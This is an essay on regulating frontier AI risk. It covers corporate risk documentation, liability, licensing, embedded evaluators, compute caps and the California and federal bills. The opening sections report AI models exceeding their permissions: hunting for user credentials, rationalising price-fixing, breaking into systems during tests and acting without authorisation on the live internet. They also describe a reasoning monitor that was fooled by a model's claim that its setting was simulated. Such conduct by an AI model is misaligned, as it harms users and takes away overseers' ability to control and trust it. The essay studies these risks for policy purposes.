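Anthropic had seen both faults before. Its earlier *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models, described a model that searched for users' credentials and another that found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation. Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, and that it had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. In its published assessments, Anthropic had therefore identified the right kind of danger but underestimated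 how severely a model would misbehave.

They also missed the place where the danger was greatest, which was the testing itself. The break-ins happened during Anthropic's routine pre-release tests, for which it had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The EU's Code of Practice calls for tests of this kind. Testing whether a model can attack a network may lead it to attack one, whereas inspecting a valve on an oil platform doesn't normally make it leak. A frontier developer therefore has to assess the risks of its own testing, including mistakes by the firms that build the tests.

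Government testers face the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model was deliberately given internet access for the test.

There is some evidence that newer models are safer in this respect. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company thinks changes in training may explain the improvement. It warns that the result may not apply to the real internet, because before doing harm the newer models always said, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

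Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would now catch the original incidents, and its new live monitors reliably did. Another monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

Counting break-ins won't soon show whether real harm is falling. Anthropic knew of none until it searched its records in July and found three. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. OpenAI's figure tripled when the attorney general asked. If the companies report more incidents in 2027, the reason may be more dangerous models or more thorough searches.

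## What would make the duty change conduct as well as paperwork?

Scholars who study how companies respond to law described much of this behaviour long before anyone regulated AI. They argue that when a law requires firms to manage their own risks, they write documents that protect the company, and regulators and courts gradually accept those documents as evidence of safety. People exposed to the risk may then be worse off than they would be without the law, because it becomes harder to show that the firm did anything wrong.

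### How documents come to stand for safety

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described the start of this process in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can seldom observe whether a hospital gives good care, so they check its system for controlling quality. The hospital then reorganises its work around things auditors can check, such as written objectives, forms and signatures. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power added that professionals who expect blame after an accident start managing the risk to their own reputations. At the admissions company, an engineer who thinks the program treats one group unfairly might write a careful memo about "potential performance variation". Managers would learn very little from the memo, but it would protect the engineer from later blame.

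Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how such paperwork acquires legal force. The United States banned discrimination at work in 1964 without fully defining it. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which Edelman called *symbolic structures* because they signal compliance whether or not they reduce discrimination. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted them as protection against lawsuits. Judges deciding whether an employer had behaved properly then looked at what respectable employers did, so employers helped define what the law required of them.

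Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely to treat the mere presence of these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something the judges couldn't observe.

Lawsuits over AI will often meet both conditions. A rejected applicant is a weak opponent for a software company, and a judge can't tell by looking at a program whether it treats vocational students fairly. The company could produce a risk file that closely follows a European standard but applies a limit the company chose itself. A judge would need some confidence to call that file unreasonable, especially if every other provider had a similar one.

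Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), objects to the choice of risk regulation itself. She argues that this approach tends to focus on fixing a technology so that companies can use it, and seldom on whether they should use it at all. It also struggles with harms that are hard to quantify, can make political choices look technical, and usually does nothing to compensate the injured. The admissions company's file lists 40 wrongly rejected students as an acceptable residual risk, but it doesn't give any of them a place or money.

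This criticism holds only if a firm's documents have little connection with its conduct and outsiders can't tell, which isn't always so. Factories in states with planning laws did cut their toxic releases, and the states could see the figures. In Edelman's own field, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied 708 American workplaces over three decades for *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular staff or a committee responsible for the result did more. A risk duty will therefore probably work better if it makes a named manager responsible and requires an outcome to be measured.

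### Evidence for later laws, and what it costs

Documents that don't change a company's conduct may still help lawmakers write later laws. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on California's SB 53, Ziosi and the other contributors describe an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people unprotected. The report presents SB 53 as a way out, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies check the claims, and later laws build on what everyone has learned.

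For this to work, the documents must contain accurate information that officials can compare, somebody in government must read them, and legislators must act before the information is out of date. California's first year supports the argument only in part. Legislators did act quickly. On 7 December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a much tougher bill, AB 1. But so far the law has produced evidence mainly about its own gaps. Bauer-Kahan's office writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from voluntary reports.

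Companies make the opposite complaint, that these duties cost too much and slow down smaller firms. Renda and colleagues, in a 2021 study for the European Commission, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup would take at least 19 percent of a year's revenue from a start-up with annual sales of €1 million, but at most about 0.03 percent from a company with sales of €1 billion. If the start-up gave up, universities would have fewer programs to choose from, and the remaining ones might be no safer.

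The complaint is convincing if most of the cost is fixed, the duty reaches small firms, and the gain in safety is worth less than the cost. That is plausible for some makers of hiring or admissions software, but much less so for frontier developers, since the main duties in the American state laws apply only to large companies. Some opponents also say that such laws help the largest AI companies by burdening their rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *RTFB*, a commentary on California's new bills, that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs and so would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

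The critics and the companies can both be right, because a firm can spend a lot of money on documents that change nothing.

### Which weakness would each remedy address?

Under most of these laws, the company chooses the method, sets the acceptable level of risk and checks much of its own work. Five remedies would each fix some of these weaknesses but not all of them.

| Remedy | Method | Acceptable level | Checking |
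|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit set by the regulator** | Only if the rule also specifies the test | Yes | No |
| **Proof of safety before release** | Partly, since the regulator can reject weak evidence | Yes, case by case | Yes, before release |
| **Liability for harm** | Indirectly, through the threat of a lawsuit | A court decides afterwards | Usually only after harm |
| **Evaluators inside the company** | Partly, since they can call for better tests | Not without a separate criterion | Yes, continuously |
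| **Limits on development** | No | No, they limit the pace of progress | Only if someone verifies the company's records |

### Limits set by the regulator

In the example of the large test network, one developer tightened its safeguards when a model succeeded in 20 percent of attempts, and a rival waited until 50 percent. A legal limit would hold both to the same figure. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to "define the safe frontier" in law in 2027.

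The main objection to a limit is that the result depends on the test. The developer's model would pass a 20 percent limit in the one-hour test and fail it in the ten-hour test, so the regulator would also have to set the test conditions and revise them whenever models improved.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, for example how far its model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. It would then use that figure to set limits on capabilities, which testers can measure more reliably than risk. The paper advises companies, but describes regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk.

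A legal limit would suit admissions software better. A regulator could set a maximum difference in wrongful rejections between groups, and re-reading a sample of rejected files would show whether a program stayed within that limit.

### Proof before release

Under a licensing system, the developer has to persuade a regulator that its model is safe enough, perhaps with a safety case like those for North Sea platforms. Licensing makes the biggest difference when the evidence is poor. If nobody can show whether the risk of the hospital attack is below the limit, the developer fails to prove its case and the model stays off the market.

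In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal law of this kind. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require developers to get federal approval before deploying them. It would also permanently ban superintelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

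A licensing office works only as well as it can judge the evidence. If nobody can reliably estimate a model's risk, the office must either refuse nearly all models, including useful ones, or approve some on arguments it can't verify. A careless approval can do harm, because customers trust it and the company can cite it in court. The 737 MAX had official approval before its two fatal crashes. A licence that applied only at release also wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased model.

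### Paying for the harm

The law could instead make a developer pay for the harm its model causes, with the risk assessment as evidence. If the developer had described the hospital attack in its assessment and rejected a €50,000 safeguard, the victims' lawyers would read that page to the court. They would ask the developer to explain the omission if the assessment didn't mention the attack.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped such victims by letting courts order the providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a provider's fault caused the AI's harmful output, which is otherwise very hard for a victim to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the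 market after 9 December 2026, has some similar rules and includes software. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a student could not use it to claim for a lost university place.

Liability deters poorly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of doing €100 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most €20 billion. The expected harm is €100 million, but the developer expects to pay only €20 million. A €50 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for society but not for the developer. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages in smaller cases when the same conduct could have caused a disaster too large to compensate.

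Because assessments can be used as evidence, lawyers also have a reason to keep candid doubts out of them. A court could reduce that incentive by counting a missing or evasive assessment against the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would station evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state would assign them, so a developer could not pick a lenient evaluator or withdraw its cooperation, as Anthropic can with METR. An Illinois auditor will examine a year's records after the fact, whereas an evaluator in the building could hear engineers argue about whether a one-hour test is long enough and raise the problem before the release.

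The bill would also require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they use a model internally, as well as before they release it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at immediate risk. According to Bauer-Kahan's office, the wider definition of an incident would cover last summer's losses of control. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz says the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the figure the EU uses. He says it would also treat *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk.

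The main objection concerns the evaluators. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One warning comes from banking, where American supervisors work inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report found them too deferential to the banks.

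Rotating inspectors can help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants and limits how long each may stay at one site. But California would have to find enough people who can test frontier models, and the companies it wants to inspect are trying to hire them too.

Even a tough and competent evaluator needs a criterion for acceptable risk. If the model succeeds 60 percent of the time on the ten-hour test, somebody still has to decide whether that is too dangerous. The power to issue emergency orders helps in extreme cases, but it doesn't set how much risk a developer may accept in ordinary ones.

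### Limits on development itself

On the same day in December, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would slow frontier development without first requiring evidence that a particular model is dangerous. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two restrictions that would start on 1 April 2027. Both apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

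One restriction caps the share of computing power that a developer may use for frontier research and development. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. If the cap were 40 percent, a company that uses 60 of its 100 data centres for this work would have to either move 20 of them to other tasks, such as serving customers, or keep all 60 and expand to 150 data centres. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee known as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about this kind of fractional cap.

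The other restriction is a waiting period, also of unspecified length, before a developer could use a model to automate frontier research. The wait would start when the developer last changed the model's weights. In the meantime, the developer could sell access to the model, test it, train it further or use it for safety and security work. With a three-month wait, a developer could use a model finished on 1 May to help build its successor from 1 August. This would slow a feedback loop in which each model quickly produces a better one, and give outsiders time to study the model.

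These restrictions avoid the hardest part of risk assessment, since a regulator can count chips more easily than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But they also slow harmless and useful research. Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends on how close the danger is. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. They hope the bill could, "quite optimistically", gain about a year for safety research and for national or international agreements. Someone who expects such systems in twenty years would see much less reason to accept the slowdown now.

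Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they list several ways around it. Their main concern is that models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations are exempt. Training methods have improved so much that a new model below that line may outperform an older one above it, so a company could do its research with small models and ignore the waiting period. It could also count operations in whichever way makes its research share look smallest, or let a start-up do the research.

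Developers would have to publish reports on how they divide their computing power, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then, California would have to rely largely on the developers' own figures, a weakness critics also find in compulsory risk assessment.

### The federal bills

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. It combines several of these remedies and puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a developer as "large" if, over three years, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside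 auditor every year to check that it followed the framework, much as in Illinois.

A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need an *independent verification organisation*. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, and each would propose its own methods. They would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, so they could object to the one-hour test. They would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The department could also demand the unredacted report, which the Illinois law doesn't explicitly allow.

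The bill also sets a criterion for acceptable risk, which the state laws lack. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is a weak test. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits a year and has a 0.5 percent annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, so the model passes, even if the developer refused to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would have halved the risk. The ALARP test would require the developer to add that safeguard.

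Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for leaving out detailed technical standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes and can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a statute.

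That accountability is limited. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be too dangerous, but for rare disasters this would come too late. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. This comes close to what Edelman described, because complying with a procedure would protect the verifier from liability whatever the outcome. Without that protection, few organisations would verify frontier models, because one mistake could bankrupt them.

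The bill doesn't directly require a developer to make the changes its verifier recommends, although the department's rules could require corrective action. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a renewable final one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office puts the maximum fine for violating such an order at $10 million a day.

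In return, states would lose some power. According to the summary, they could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic frontier risks, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, so it is unclear what "new" means. AB 1's evaluators and reporting deadlines would probably be barred, but it is less clear whether SB 27's limits on computing power fall under the listed subjects. Laws that apply to every kind of business would still apply, including those California is using to sue OpenAI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

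The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording would probably cover both SB 27 and AB 1. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

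Neither proposal is close to becoming law. By early December nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

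California's legislature begins its main session the next day, as White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports both state bills. But a new California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. SB 27 would need that majority within three months to meet its April deadline.
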